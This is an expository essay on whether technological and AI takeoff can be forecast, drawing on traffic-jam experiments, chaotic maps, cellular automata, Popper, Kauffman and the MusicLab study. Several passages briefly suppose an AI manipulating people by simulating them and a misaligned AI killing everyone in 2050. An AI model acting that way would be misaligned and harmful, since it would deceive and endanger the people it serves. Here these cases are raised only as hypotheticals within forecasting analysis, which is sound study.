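# Complex systems and the forecasting of technological takeoff

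## Takeoff, complexity and what a forecast can claim

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict which technologies people will develop, when, and with what effects. One of its most disputed subjects is takeoff, a period in which AI, or technology in general, improves much faster than before because its products speed up further improvement. With AI, this would happen through AI research. AI systems would help design better ones, so the next generation would arrive sooner and help design the one after it.

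Some writers hold that nobody can forecast a technological takeoff, because technology is driven by feedback, chance and inventions no one has thought of yet. Others reply that meteorologists work with complex systems every day, and that complexity only calls for a different kind of forecast. The two sides disagree partly because people use the word "forecast" for claims that vary widely in difficulty.

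### Traffic as a complex system

A complex system is a system of many interacting parts whose overall behaviour is hard to infer from the parts alone. The economist Herbert Simon gave a definition along these lines in 1962. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) adopts it and lists insect colonies, cities, social networks and financial markets as examples.

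In road traffic, for example, each driver does something simple, such as keeping up and keeping a distance, yet jams form on open roads without an accident or roadworks. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that produced such jams on purpose. The researchers laid out a circular course, 314 metres round, on the bare floor of a Japanese baseball stadium, so that no slope or narrowing could act as a bottleneck. Students drove identical small cars round it while a laser scanner at the centre recorded every car's position. The researchers varied the number of cars between 10 and 40 over two days.

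Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped or nearly stopped cars formed and travelled backwards round the track at about 20 km/h, although every driver in it was trying to go forwards. Across the sessions with 28 to 30 cars, the researchers found both free and jammed flow at the same density.

The jam is caused by feedback, a loop in which an effect acts back on its own cause. When a driver brakes, the driver behind reacts a little late and so brakes a little harder, and the next one harder still. But if the gaps are wide, the driver behind only has to ease off, so the same chain of cars damps the disturbance instead of amplifying it.

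Traffic is also nonlinear, meaning that effects are not proportional to causes, so a small change can have a large effect or none. Up to 25 cars, adding cars to the track increased the number that passed a given point each minute. Adding three more caused jams. The threshold, the level at which a system's behaviour changes in kind, lay somewhere between 25 and 28 cars on this track.

Expressway data give a decent forecast of the density at which jams start on the track. On an expressway where cars run freely at 120 km/h, jams set in at around 25 cars per kilometre. Cars on the track ran freely at about 40 km/h, a third of that speed. If drivers leave gaps in proportion to their speed, jams on the track should start at about 75 cars per kilometre, or 24 cars on the circle. These figures don't predict which driver will brake first, or whether a session with 29 cars will jam at all.

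A regularity in a social system lapses if people change the habits it rests on. On the first day the students drove so cautiously that their speeds did not become more uneven as the track filled up, although speeds on real roads do. Tadaki and colleagues excluded that day's data from the main analysis, except for the warm-up sessions. People can even react to the forecast. Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the predictions, the prices move, and the new prices feed into the next predictions.

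Kolt and colleagues apply the same vocabulary to AI, comparing apparently sudden jumps in a language model's abilities to water freezing. A model's training error falls along a smooth curve as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities are much harder to foresee and can seem to appear suddenly. GPT-3, a 2020 model built much like its smaller predecessors, could learn a new task from a few demonstrations, an ability that came with its larger size.

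### Good's explosion and Vinge's wall

The classic argument for a takeoff comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

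This is amplifying feedback, as in the brake-light example, but here each design leads to a better one. The argument doesn't establish how fast designs improve. "Better" may mean much better or barely better, and if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the loop can continue without anything an observer would call an explosion. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the definition alone is not enough to show this.

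Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was more reserved about what would follow. He expected society to change in "an unimaginable way" and machines to design later machines, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that current models could not predict what would follow the creation of minds more intelligent than humans. He drew an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests adaptations through the survival or death of animals, whereas humans can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests much faster still would surpass humans as humans surpassed other animals, and would create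 still more intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals. Vinge called this event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that science-fiction writers, whose job is to extrapolate, had already begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. This forecast does not contradict his view that the world after that arrival cannot be foreseen, but the two claims need separate evidence.

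As of December 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. Both the companies and governments therefore now have a practical reason to ask whether anyone can forecast a takeoff, and which features of it.

### Five things a forecast may claim

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, because anyone who accepts it must expect some futures and rule out others. They sort such statements into dates and outcomes, scenarios, plans that would reach a goal if somebody carried them out, and general claims about the field, such as that AI is impossible. For takeoff it helps to divide the matter differently and to keep dates apart from outcomes. A forecaster may claim any of the following:

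- *That an event will happen.* Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, because the competitive advantage of each advance in automation is too great for every government and company to forgo. A claim like this has no deadline, so the passing of time never refutes it.
- *When it will happen.* Vinge's answer was between 2005 and 2030.
- *How fast change will go once it has begun.* Vinge expected it to outrun every earlier technical revolution and speculated about the state of the world a month or two later, or even a day or two. Pace can be easier to know than timing. The jam on the stadium floor crept backwards at about the speed of jams on real expressways, whenever it happened to form.
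- *What follows it.* Mass unemployment, human extinction and a golden age are all claims of this type. For the period just after the Singularity, Vinge said he had only analogies.
- *What would happen under a stated condition.* Vinge considered the possibility that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. The hardware of the time might then fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, he wrote, there might never be a Singularity, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

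A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Good's date was wrong, but his conditional claim remains untested because nobody has yet built a machine that meets his definition. Evidence about one also may not apply to another. A long record of hardware improvement helps predict when machines will reach some level of computing power. It is little help in predicting how quickly those machines would then improve themselves, and still less in predicting their effect on the labour market.

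Conditional claims matter most to people who can influence the condition. Vinge compared humanity to someone about to start an avalanche, whose small acts at the beginning may decide where it goes, though it may be unclear which nudge is the right one. This is hard to reconcile with his description of the Singularity as an opaque wall, because a person who could foresee nothing beyond it would have no reason to prefer one nudge to another. Vinge did have preferences, and much of his essay weighs better and worse outcomes, so he did not treat the future beyond the Singularity as completely unforeseeable.

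### Points, probabilities and scenarios

Forecasters also state their claims in different forms. A point forecast gives a single value, such as "human-level AI in 2029". It is easy to check, but when the outcome is uncertain it will almost certainly be off by some amount, so its usefulness depends on knowing how large such errors tend to be.

A probability forecast spreads belief over several possibilities. Good gave a rough one when he called an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century "more probable than not", which means a chance above one half. Vinge's range of years is rougher still, because "I'll be surprised" could mean odds of four to one or a hundred to one. A forecast can contain a percentage without being a probability forecast. Armstrong and colleagues cite Alan Turing's estimate of a 30% pass rate by 2000 on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human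 in written conversation. That is a point forecast of a rate, and we can't tell from it how confident Turing was.

One outcome seldom shows whether a probability forecast was good. A dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. Checking such forecasts requires many of them, and it should rain on about 70% of the days given that chance. A takeoff would supply one case, or at most a few, so readers can judge a stated probability of takeoff only indirectly, by the forecaster's record on other questions or by the model behind the number.

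A scenario describes what would follow from certain conditions, often with no probability attached. Armstrong and colleagues give an example from the economist Robin Hanson, who claims that once an AI matches human abilities and is cheap to copy and run, ordinary workers will face mass unemployment. If nobody ever builds such a system, Hanson's claim goes untested. Readers often mistake a vivid scenario for a prediction that its conditions will come about, and dates in the scenario make this mistake easier.

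### Three positions

With these distinctions in place, the dispute comes down to three positions:

(a) Technological futures are unforecastable in principle.

(b) Details and dates are unforecastable, but statistics, limits and conditional outcomes are not.

(c) Smooth trends make even dates forecastable.

Vinge holds position (a) only for the world beyond greater-than-human intelligence. Others defend broader versions, arguing that tiny differences grow unchecked in chaotic systems, or that no one can know the result of some processes without running them step by step.

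J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist turned complexity scientist at Oxford, represents position (b). In *Out of Control*, a book with a chapter on prediction, he compares chaos to a hit record whose well-known side is "You can't predict far" and whose flip side is "You can predict short." This distinction between near and far is not quite the one between dates and statistics, but his later work supplies what is missing. UChicago News presents his programme as an effort to predict the economy the way meteorologists predict the weather, including by simulating a new policy's effects before a government adopts it, which is a form of conditional forecasting. Farmer has also worked on forecasting technology costs, one of the subjects of Hear This Idea's *Doyne Farmer on Complexity and Predicting Technological Progress*.

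The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil holds position (c). According to Armstrong and colleagues, he groups biological evolution, technology and computing into one category of accelerating processes and derives from it the time left until the Singularity. A key input is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Since 2005 he has forecast human-level AI for 2029 and the Singularity for 2045.

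These are positions about claims, and they make poor labels for people or schools. Vinge, for example, reasoned from a hardware trend up to the singularity, much as Kurzweil does, but declared the models useless beyond it.

Each position implies a different record for past forecasts. If (a) is right, careful methods should have done no better than naive guesses, at least over long horizons. If (b) is right, outcomes should have fallen within the stated error ranges about as often as claimed, while particular inventions and dates varied widely. If (c) is right, dates extrapolated from long trends should have been roughly accurate.

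Even with a good record, a forecast can fail when a system crosses a threshold, as the stadium experiment shows. Someone who had seen only the sessions with 10 to 25 cars, and drew a line through the results, would have expected the track to carry more traffic as cars were added, and would have been wrong at 28 cars. Someone who also knew the expressway figures could have placed the threshold to within a few cars. For takeoff, much depends on whether any earlier episode or theory can be used in the same way to locate any threshold.

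## Arguments that technological change cannot be predicted

Writers who defend position (a), that the future of technology cannot in principle be forecast, rely mostly on four arguments. Each concerns a different obstacle to forecasting, so a reply that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Chaos and the doubling of errors

Chaos is deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Even a rule as simple as x → 4x(1−x), applied repeatedly to a number between 0 and 1, can produce it. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943, then 0.0225. Anyone who starts from exactly 0.3 will get the same numbers, because the rule involves no randomness.

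Now suppose the true starting value was 0.300001, so the measurement of 0.3 was off by one millionth. After 10 steps the two sequences still nearly agree, at 0.0434 and 0.0430. After 20 steps, the sequence that began at 0.3 is at 0.94 and the other is at 0.03.

Writing x as sin²θ shows why. Because 4 sin²θ cos²θ equals sin²(2θ), each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it. The error in x grows more on some steps than on others, but on average it doubles. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so an error of one in a million grows to fill the whole range in about 20 steps. Measuring x a thousand times more precisely adds only about 10 steps, since ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

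The usual measure of this growth is the Lyapunov time, the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. For this map it is about 1.4 steps. In any chaotic system, the forecasting horizon is roughly the Lyapunov time multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the tolerable error to the initial error. Better instruments reduce the initial error but extend the horizon very little, because a logarithm grows so slowly.

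The doubling of angles also makes the long-run statistics easy to work out. For almost every starting value, the angles spread evenly over the half circle from 0 to 180 degrees. Exceptions include a sequence that starts at exactly 0.75, which stays there. Since x exceeds 0.9 when the angle is between about 71.6 and 108.4 degrees, which is 20.5% of the half circle, x is above 0.9 on about 20.5% of steps in the long run. A small error in the starting value doesn't change that share.

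Weather and climate differ in predictability. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, writes in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) that nobody can predict the weather more than 10 days out, but that averages of past weather still support statistical forecasts. Beyond 10 days, a more detailed model of the atmosphere does worse than those averages.

AI Impacts is mainly concerned with what a superintelligent AI could foresee, and it compares three games. Almost anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. In chess, humans are far below the best possible play, and computers have beaten the best of them since 1997. In pinball, neither a human nor any conceivable machine can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before coming back, because its motion is chaotic. The human brain may be partly chaotic too. Where networks of neurons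 behave chaotically, their Lyapunov time is typically less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of a brain would soon do something different from the original. If so, an AI could not manipulate people by simulating each of them in detail and choosing the words that worked best on the simulation.

It is less clear how much chaos would limit a superintelligence. Humans plan quite successfully in a chaotic world, so the fact that chaos is common doesn't show that no planner can get far. To set a low ceiling on machine intelligence, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity there is to find. AI Impacts doesn't claim this, and expects intelligence to give some advantage even in chaotic systems. A planner can also influence processes it can't predict. A good pinball player, for example, keeps the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board. In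 *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern quotes a paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann that makes the same point: we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones.

The argument that technological change is chaotic is incomplete without an estimate of the Lyapunov time, which is needed to tell whether forecasts fail after a week or after a century. The slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be below 100,000 years, in which case chaos hardly limits forecasts on a human timescale. It is also hard to prove that markets and other systems with very many parts are chaotic at all.

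Forecasters can rely on stable statistics only if the process is stationary, meaning that the rules generating it do not change over time. Suppose the multiplier in the map falls from 4 to 3.6. The largest value the map can then produce is 0.9, so the share of steps above 0.9 drops from 20.5% to zero. An observer who had counted a million steps under the old multiplier would have a very precise figure for that share, but it would be wrong under the new one. A takeoff is by definition a change in the pace of improvement, so it isn't stationary, and long-run averages from before it may not apply once it begins.

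Non-stationary processes can still be forecast. Someone who knew how the map's statistics depend on the multiplier, and how the multiplier would change, could calculate the new share in advance. Climate scientists similarly use physics to calculate how average temperatures respond to added carbon dioxide. A forecaster of takeoff would need a comparable relation between research effort and progress.

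### Computations without shortcuts

Forecasts of chaotic systems fail because forecasters never know the starting state exactly. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram described an obstacle that would remain even if they did. He calls a process computationally irreducible if its outcome can be found only by running every step, or by doing almost as much work in some other way. A planet's motion on a simple orbit is reducible, because a formula gives its position on any date without calculating the positions in between.

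Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells that are either black or white. At each step, every cell takes a new colour that depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule sets the new colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbers from 0 to 255. Some quickly produce a uniform row or a repeating pattern. Others, such as rule 30, produce patterns that look random for as long as anyone has run them.

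Wolfram explains irreducibility by arguing that a predictor has to outrun the system it predicts, which requires more sophisticated computations than the system performs. But his Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations of the same sophistication. Brains and computers would then have no general advantage over the systems they study. The principle is a sweeping conjecture, and proofs of irreducibility for particular systems are rare.

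Wolfram later applied the idea to AI in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History* (2023), writing that anyone trying to predict how the history of AI will unfold runs into computational irreducibility.

Physicists have long known one way around this kind of obstacle, called coarse-graining, which is to describe a system by averages or totals instead of by every detail. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing roughly 10²⁵ air molecules. Each molecule follows a chaotic path that nobody can predict beyond a few collisions, but the temperature of the room is easy to forecast. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to coarse-grain all 256 of Wolfram's rules.

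They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and looked for a way to summarise each block as a single coarse cell. They required that running the original rule for several steps and then summarising give exactly the same result as summarising first and then running some simpler rule for one step. If the two results always agree, a forecaster who needs only the summary can run the simpler rule instead.

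Rule 146, for example, produces a seemingly random pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. These blocks follow rule 128 exactly. Under rule 128, a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are also black, so every black region shrinks steadily from its edges until it is gone. The fate of the larger black patches in rule 146 is therefore easy to forecast, although the fine detail around them looks impossible to predict.

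Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, but their result for Rule 110, the case most relevant to Wolfram's argument, is less impressive. To their knowledge, Rule 110 was the only elementary rule that anyone had proved irreducible. They found that it never generates the pattern white, black, white, black, white, which can occur only in the starting row. A coarse description that records only whether this pattern is present is enough to predict its absence correctly at every later step, but almost nobody would want that forecast.

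Israeli and Goldenfeld conceded as much in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), and offered a better example, an automaton with 14 colours that can carry out any computation a computer can. Its designers had left part of its rule table open. Once Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the gaps suitably, blocks of its cells followed a four-colour rule under which nothing ever changes. This coarse description tracks three kinds of lasting structure in the original and ignores everything else. Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that almost every automaton becomes simple at a large enough scale. The evidence is fairly strong for the trivial kind of simplicity found in rule 110. For more informative descriptions, they rely on experiments with randomly generated rules, and they say they can't prove the general claim.

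That leaves 16 rules, including rule 30. Song and Grochow (2020) extended the search in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*. Blocks of seven cells have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible summaries, too many to try one at a time, so they wrote an algorithm that abandons a line of search as soon as it produces a contradiction. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 rules. Nobody knows whether larger blocks would yield a coarse description of these rules. Four of the 16 settle into simple repeating behaviour, so failing to find a coarse-graining does not prove that a rule is unpredictable.

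These results show that an irreducible system can still be predictable in some respects. But a forecaster can't use them to determine which averages of a given system will be predictable. In many cases Israeli and Goldenfeld found several valid summaries of the same rule, but the rule determined which ones worked. The cost of a unit of computing power may be a summary that works for technology, but no theorem about automata can establish that. Economies also differ from automata in that people change an economy's rules over time, while an automaton's rule stays fixed.

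Wolfram accepts part of the reply. He holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that one can predict without running every step. He points to something like one in the jobs Americans have reported to the census since 1850. Inventions sometimes come suddenly, he remarks, but large changes in the number of jobs always seem to take decades. This is the kind of coarse-grained regularity a forecaster would want, although it rests on a period without a takeoff.

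### Popper and the knowledge of tomorrow

The philosopher Karl Popper published the best-known argument against historical forecasting in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant an approach to social science that takes prediction of history as its main aim and tries to reach it by finding history's laws or trends. Marxism was his leading example. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument in full. It has five steps:

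1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no science of history that yields predictions as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore the main aim of historicism is misconceived.

Popper regarded the second step as decisive. If knowledge grows at all, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who predicted the content of the theory of relativity in 1900 would have had to state the theory, so physicists would have had it then. Popper gave a formal proof in a later book, *The Open Universe*, and credited the technique to Alan Turing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no scientific predictor,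 human or otherwise, can predict its own future results.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, an article from an institute that promotes Austrian economics, objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody has it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The author conjectures from past experience that the future will bring a great deal of unforeseen knowledge, but holds that logic alone cannot establish this.

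For takeoff, it is more useful to ask whether the argument covers the rate of discovery as well as its content. A forecaster can consistently predict that mathematicians will prove at least 50,000 new theorems next year, even if the forecaster doesn't know any of them. *Predicting future knowledge* likewise finds no inherent problem in predicting that people will make a certain discovery, but says its nature is "bound to be unfathomable". People early in the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Popper's logic therefore supports the second step for the content of discoveries but leaves open their number, their pace and some of their effects. Richard McDonough similarly finds that the argument refutes certain forms of historicism, in particular the "scientific" kind.

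Popper had a separate objection to forecasts of rates, however. Most of them extrapolate a trend, and he insisted that, unlike a law, which holds everywhere and always, a trend depends on conditions and may stop or reverse if they change. He knew that astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, but held that such long-range prophecy works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Modern society, unlike the solar system, does not come close to meeting these conditions. The statistics of the chaotic map also depended on stationarity.

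Popper allowed conditional predictions, writing that his argument was compatible with testing an economic theory by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. This became the main point in an exchange between Masrani, a critic of longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a top moral priority), and Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Daniel argued that forecasting AI is harder than forecasting the climate but not different in kind. In both cases, he said, one can work out what follows if current trends continue, such as how soon a given sum would buy as much computing power as a brain has. Masrani replied that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, such as the greenhouse effect, while AI forecasts rest only on trends, which can stop, as a child's growth does.

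The distinction is sound, but climate forecasts don't fall wholly on one side of it. How warm the world will be in 2100 depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit until then, which depends on policy and on technologies not yet invented. Physical law only connects the emissions to the warming. Masrani dismisses many climate predictions eighty or a hundred years ahead as practically meaningless, which makes climate an awkward example of successful long-range forecasting. Conditional forecasts are still possible for both climate and technology, but the link between the condition and the result is much better understood for climate.

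During a takeoff, it is also harder to forecast the rate of discovery without knowing what will be discovered. In ordinary times, thousands of discoveries contribute to a trend, so a forecaster can ignore the content of any one of them. But some discoveries are about how to do research. Once AI systems do research themselves, a better method of training them could change the pace of all later discoveries. Nobody can state such a method in advance, and a forecast of the rate would miss its effect. Popper's argument therefore has more force against forecasts of a takeoff itself than against forecasts of the years leading up to it.

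### Kauffman and the uses nobody can list

Popper denied that people can know which discovery will come. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman, recently with Andrea Roli and others, has made the more radical claim that people cannot even list the possibilities in advance.

*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) argues that someone who knows an engine block can serve as a paperweight cannot deduce from this that it can also crack open coconuts. An object's uses depend on what else is around and what somebody needs done, so they have no natural order and no end. Body parts gain new uses through evolution in the same way. The swim bladder, which fish use to control their buoyancy, evolved from the lungs of lungfish.

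Each new use then makes further ones possible. Kauffman calls whatever could arise in one step from what exists now the "adjacent possible". Swim bladders were in the adjacent possible once lungfish existed, but not when all life was single-celled. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) concludes that evolution keeps changing the space of possibilities in ways that nobody can state beforehand. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) adds that an organism and its niche define each other, so nobody can list the niches first and then ask which organisms will fill them.

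In *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009), Kauffman argues that assigning probabilities requires knowing the sample space, the full set of possible outcomes. For coin tosses, everyone knows the possible outcomes and can count how often each occurs. The mathematician Laplace instead gave each of N equally likely possibilities a chance of one in N. But nobody knows all the possible new uses of existing parts, so there are no outcomes to count and no N. Kauffman concludes that no one can say how likely any of these innovations is under either approach. If the same holds for technology, a statement such as "there is a 30% chance of a takeoff by 2040" has no meaning.

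The claim about mathematics goes too far. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) argues that since nobody can list the uses of an engine block or of a screwdriver, nobody can prove that the two sets of uses are identical, and that therefore no mathematics based on set theory can deduce the future of the biosphere. But mathematicians routinely work with sets they can't list. No list can contain every number between 0 and 1, and the chaotic map above is defined on those numbers. Kauffman could answer that there is a clear test for being a number between 0 and 1, whereas nobody has one for being a use of a screwdriver. That is a fair point about detailed models of what will evolve, but it doesn't show that every mathematical description of the process must fail.

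The claim about probability also has a weak point, because forecasters can assign a probability to a broad category of outcomes without listing every outcome in it. A meteorologist gives the chance of rain without listing the possible shapes of the clouds. "Somebody finds an important new use for this material within ten years" is either true or false, and a forecaster can give it a probability without knowing the use. A standard method also exists for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. I. J. Good, whose idea of an intelligence explosion started the debate about takeoff, published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Turing. If a collector catches 1,000 butterflies and 40 of them are each the only one of its species in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 4%.

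The method works only if the collector keeps drawing at random from the same population. If each new species brought others into being, as Kauffman thinks inventions do, the 4% figure would soon be out of date. His argument therefore has some force here, but it supports only the claim that the frequency of surprises may change, which is far weaker than the claim that probabilities don't exist.

Researchers close to Kauffman's programme also treat rates as open to theory. *Biocosmology* (2022) says that writing governing laws for biological complexity is "at the very least" a pragmatic impossibility, and notes that some deny such laws are possible even in principle. It then develops a theory of how fast the adjacent possible grows, based on an equation for inventions that combine earlier ones. A theory of this type does not address particular innovations such as swim bladders or screwdrivers,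 but it does address how fast new things appear.

### What follows from unpredictability

People who accept some of these arguments conclude either that there is no need to expect a takeoff or that everyone should prepare for one.

Masrani lists "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" among the "completely nonsensical" predictions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) Even if Masrani is right about the forecast, it doesn't follow that AGI won't arrive. Concluding that there will be no takeoff because nobody can forecast one requires a further premise, such as that unpredictable processes don't produce large, sudden changes. That premise is false in general: on the stadium track, traffic jammed even though nobody could have predicted which driver would brake first. Popper's argument even supports the possibility of such changes,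 since it assumes that new knowledge can change history in ways no one expected.

A more careful sceptical argument concerns the limits on what the AI itself can predict. In a version AI Impacts describes, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term ones, where everybody relies on rules of thumb. Their evidence comes from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If long-range success depends little on intelligence, a superintelligent AI might not run a company much better than a human with good AI advisers. AI Impacts replies that companies may choose charismatic chief executives over more intelligent ones, which would also explain the Swedish figures. It also thinks that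 chaos makes additional intelligence less useful, but not useless.

Gwern examines a similar argument based on the difficulty of computation. The writer Ramez Naam supposes that the effort of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, and the feedback loop would die out. According to Gwern, a general version of this argument requires that most important tasks are of the hardest kind, that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the next best, that slightly larger solutions bring only slightly larger rewards, and that these small advantages do not add up over time or across many copies of the AI.

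Each premise is open to doubt. The proofs of difficulty mostly concern exact solutions in the worst case, and approximate solutions are often good enough in practice. Finding the shortest tour through a large set of cities is a textbook intractable problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Explicit models of AI progress are needed to assess whether research bottlenecks would stop the loop. All these premises are predictions about technology, specifically about the returns to intelligence, so a sceptic who holds that nobody can make such predictions can't consistently rely on them.

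The case for preparing also needs extra premises, though weaker ones. Suppose the loss from a takeoff that goes wrong would be a thousand times the cost of preparing for it, and that preparing would halve the loss. Then preparation is worthwhile if the chance of such a takeoff is above 0.2%. That threshold is low, but saying that the chance exceeds it is still a claim about probability, and the assumption that preparation halves the loss is a claim about how events would go. If Kauffman were right that such events have no probabilities, this calculation would be as meaningless as the sceptic's confidence that nothing will happen. Ignorance alone also can't show people what to prepare for, since an unpredictable future may equally hold a long stagnation, which would require quite different precautions. In the exchange with Masrani, Daniel accepted that one has to put numbers on the uncertainty.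 He argued that a forecast of warming by 2100 is of little use if a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, kills everyone in 2050.

Wolfram argues that because AI systems are computationally irreducible, no set of rules can guarantee that they never do anything bad. From the same idea, he argues that no single AI can be best at everything, since for any achievement one specifies, some possible program exceeds it. He therefore expects an "ecosystem" of AIs with no single winner. This prospect is reassuring only if somebody actually builds the better program in time, which he doesn't establish. Wolfram grants that the ecosystem may be only the final outcome and that things could go differently in the shorter term.

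### What theory leaves to measurement

Some forecasts can be rejected on theory alone, whatever the forecaster's record. Nobody can forecast the full content of a discovery without making it, and no amount of intelligence will make it possible to predict a chaotic variable far beyond its forecast horizon.

But the dispute about takeoff depends on quantities that theory doesn't provide, such as the Lyapunov time of an industry, if an industry has one, and how often a discovery changes the pace of later discoveries. Theory also doesn't establish whether the cost of computing follows a rule of its own, as the blocks of rule 146 do. The sound parts of Wolfram's, Popper's and Kauffman's arguments would hold whether technologies got cheaper steadily enough to support useful error ranges or their costs wandered with no pattern at all. To find out which is closer to reality, researchers have to compare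 forecasts with outcomes, or let the same social process run several times from the same start and see how far the results diverge.

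## Experiments on the predictability of social outcomes

Luck and merit are hard to tell apart in a single history. A hit song may be better than its rivals, or it may have got ahead early and stayed there because people choose what others have chosen. A game with an urn illustrates the difficulty. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and the player repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After a few thousand draws the share of red balls hardly moves, but it settles at a different value each time the game is played, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Someone who watched only one run could not learn this, and might take the share for a fixed property of the urn.

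### A market for songs, run eight times

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several copies of the same music market. Their MusicLab website offered visitors 48 songs by unknown bands to play, rate and download. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, for two successive experiments. In each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups. One group of about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight groups, called worlds, had about 700 people each and also saw how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song.

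Every world had the same songs, started with no downloads and drew on the same pool of people. If a song did well in one world and badly in another, neither its quality nor the public's taste could explain the difference.

Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are equally popular and close to 1 if only one song is popular. In the first experiment, where the songs appeared in a grid in random order, the coefficient was 0.24 in the independent group and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds. In the second, participants in the worlds saw a single column with the most popular song at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009) report coefficients of 0.19 for the independent group and 0.45 to 0.56 for the worlds. People had almost a 50% chance of playing the top song in the ranked list, compared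 with about 20% in the grid.

Success also became less predictable. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. For comparison, they repeatedly split the independent group at random into halves and measured the same difference between them. In both experiments, the worlds differed from each other more than the halves did. Ranking the songs raised unpredictability by about another 50%, although that increase just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). Inequality and unpredictability rise together because the feedback that widens the gaps between songs also magnifies chance differences in the first few downloads.

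Quality still mattered. The independent group's favorite songs rarely did badly in the worlds, and its least favorite rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

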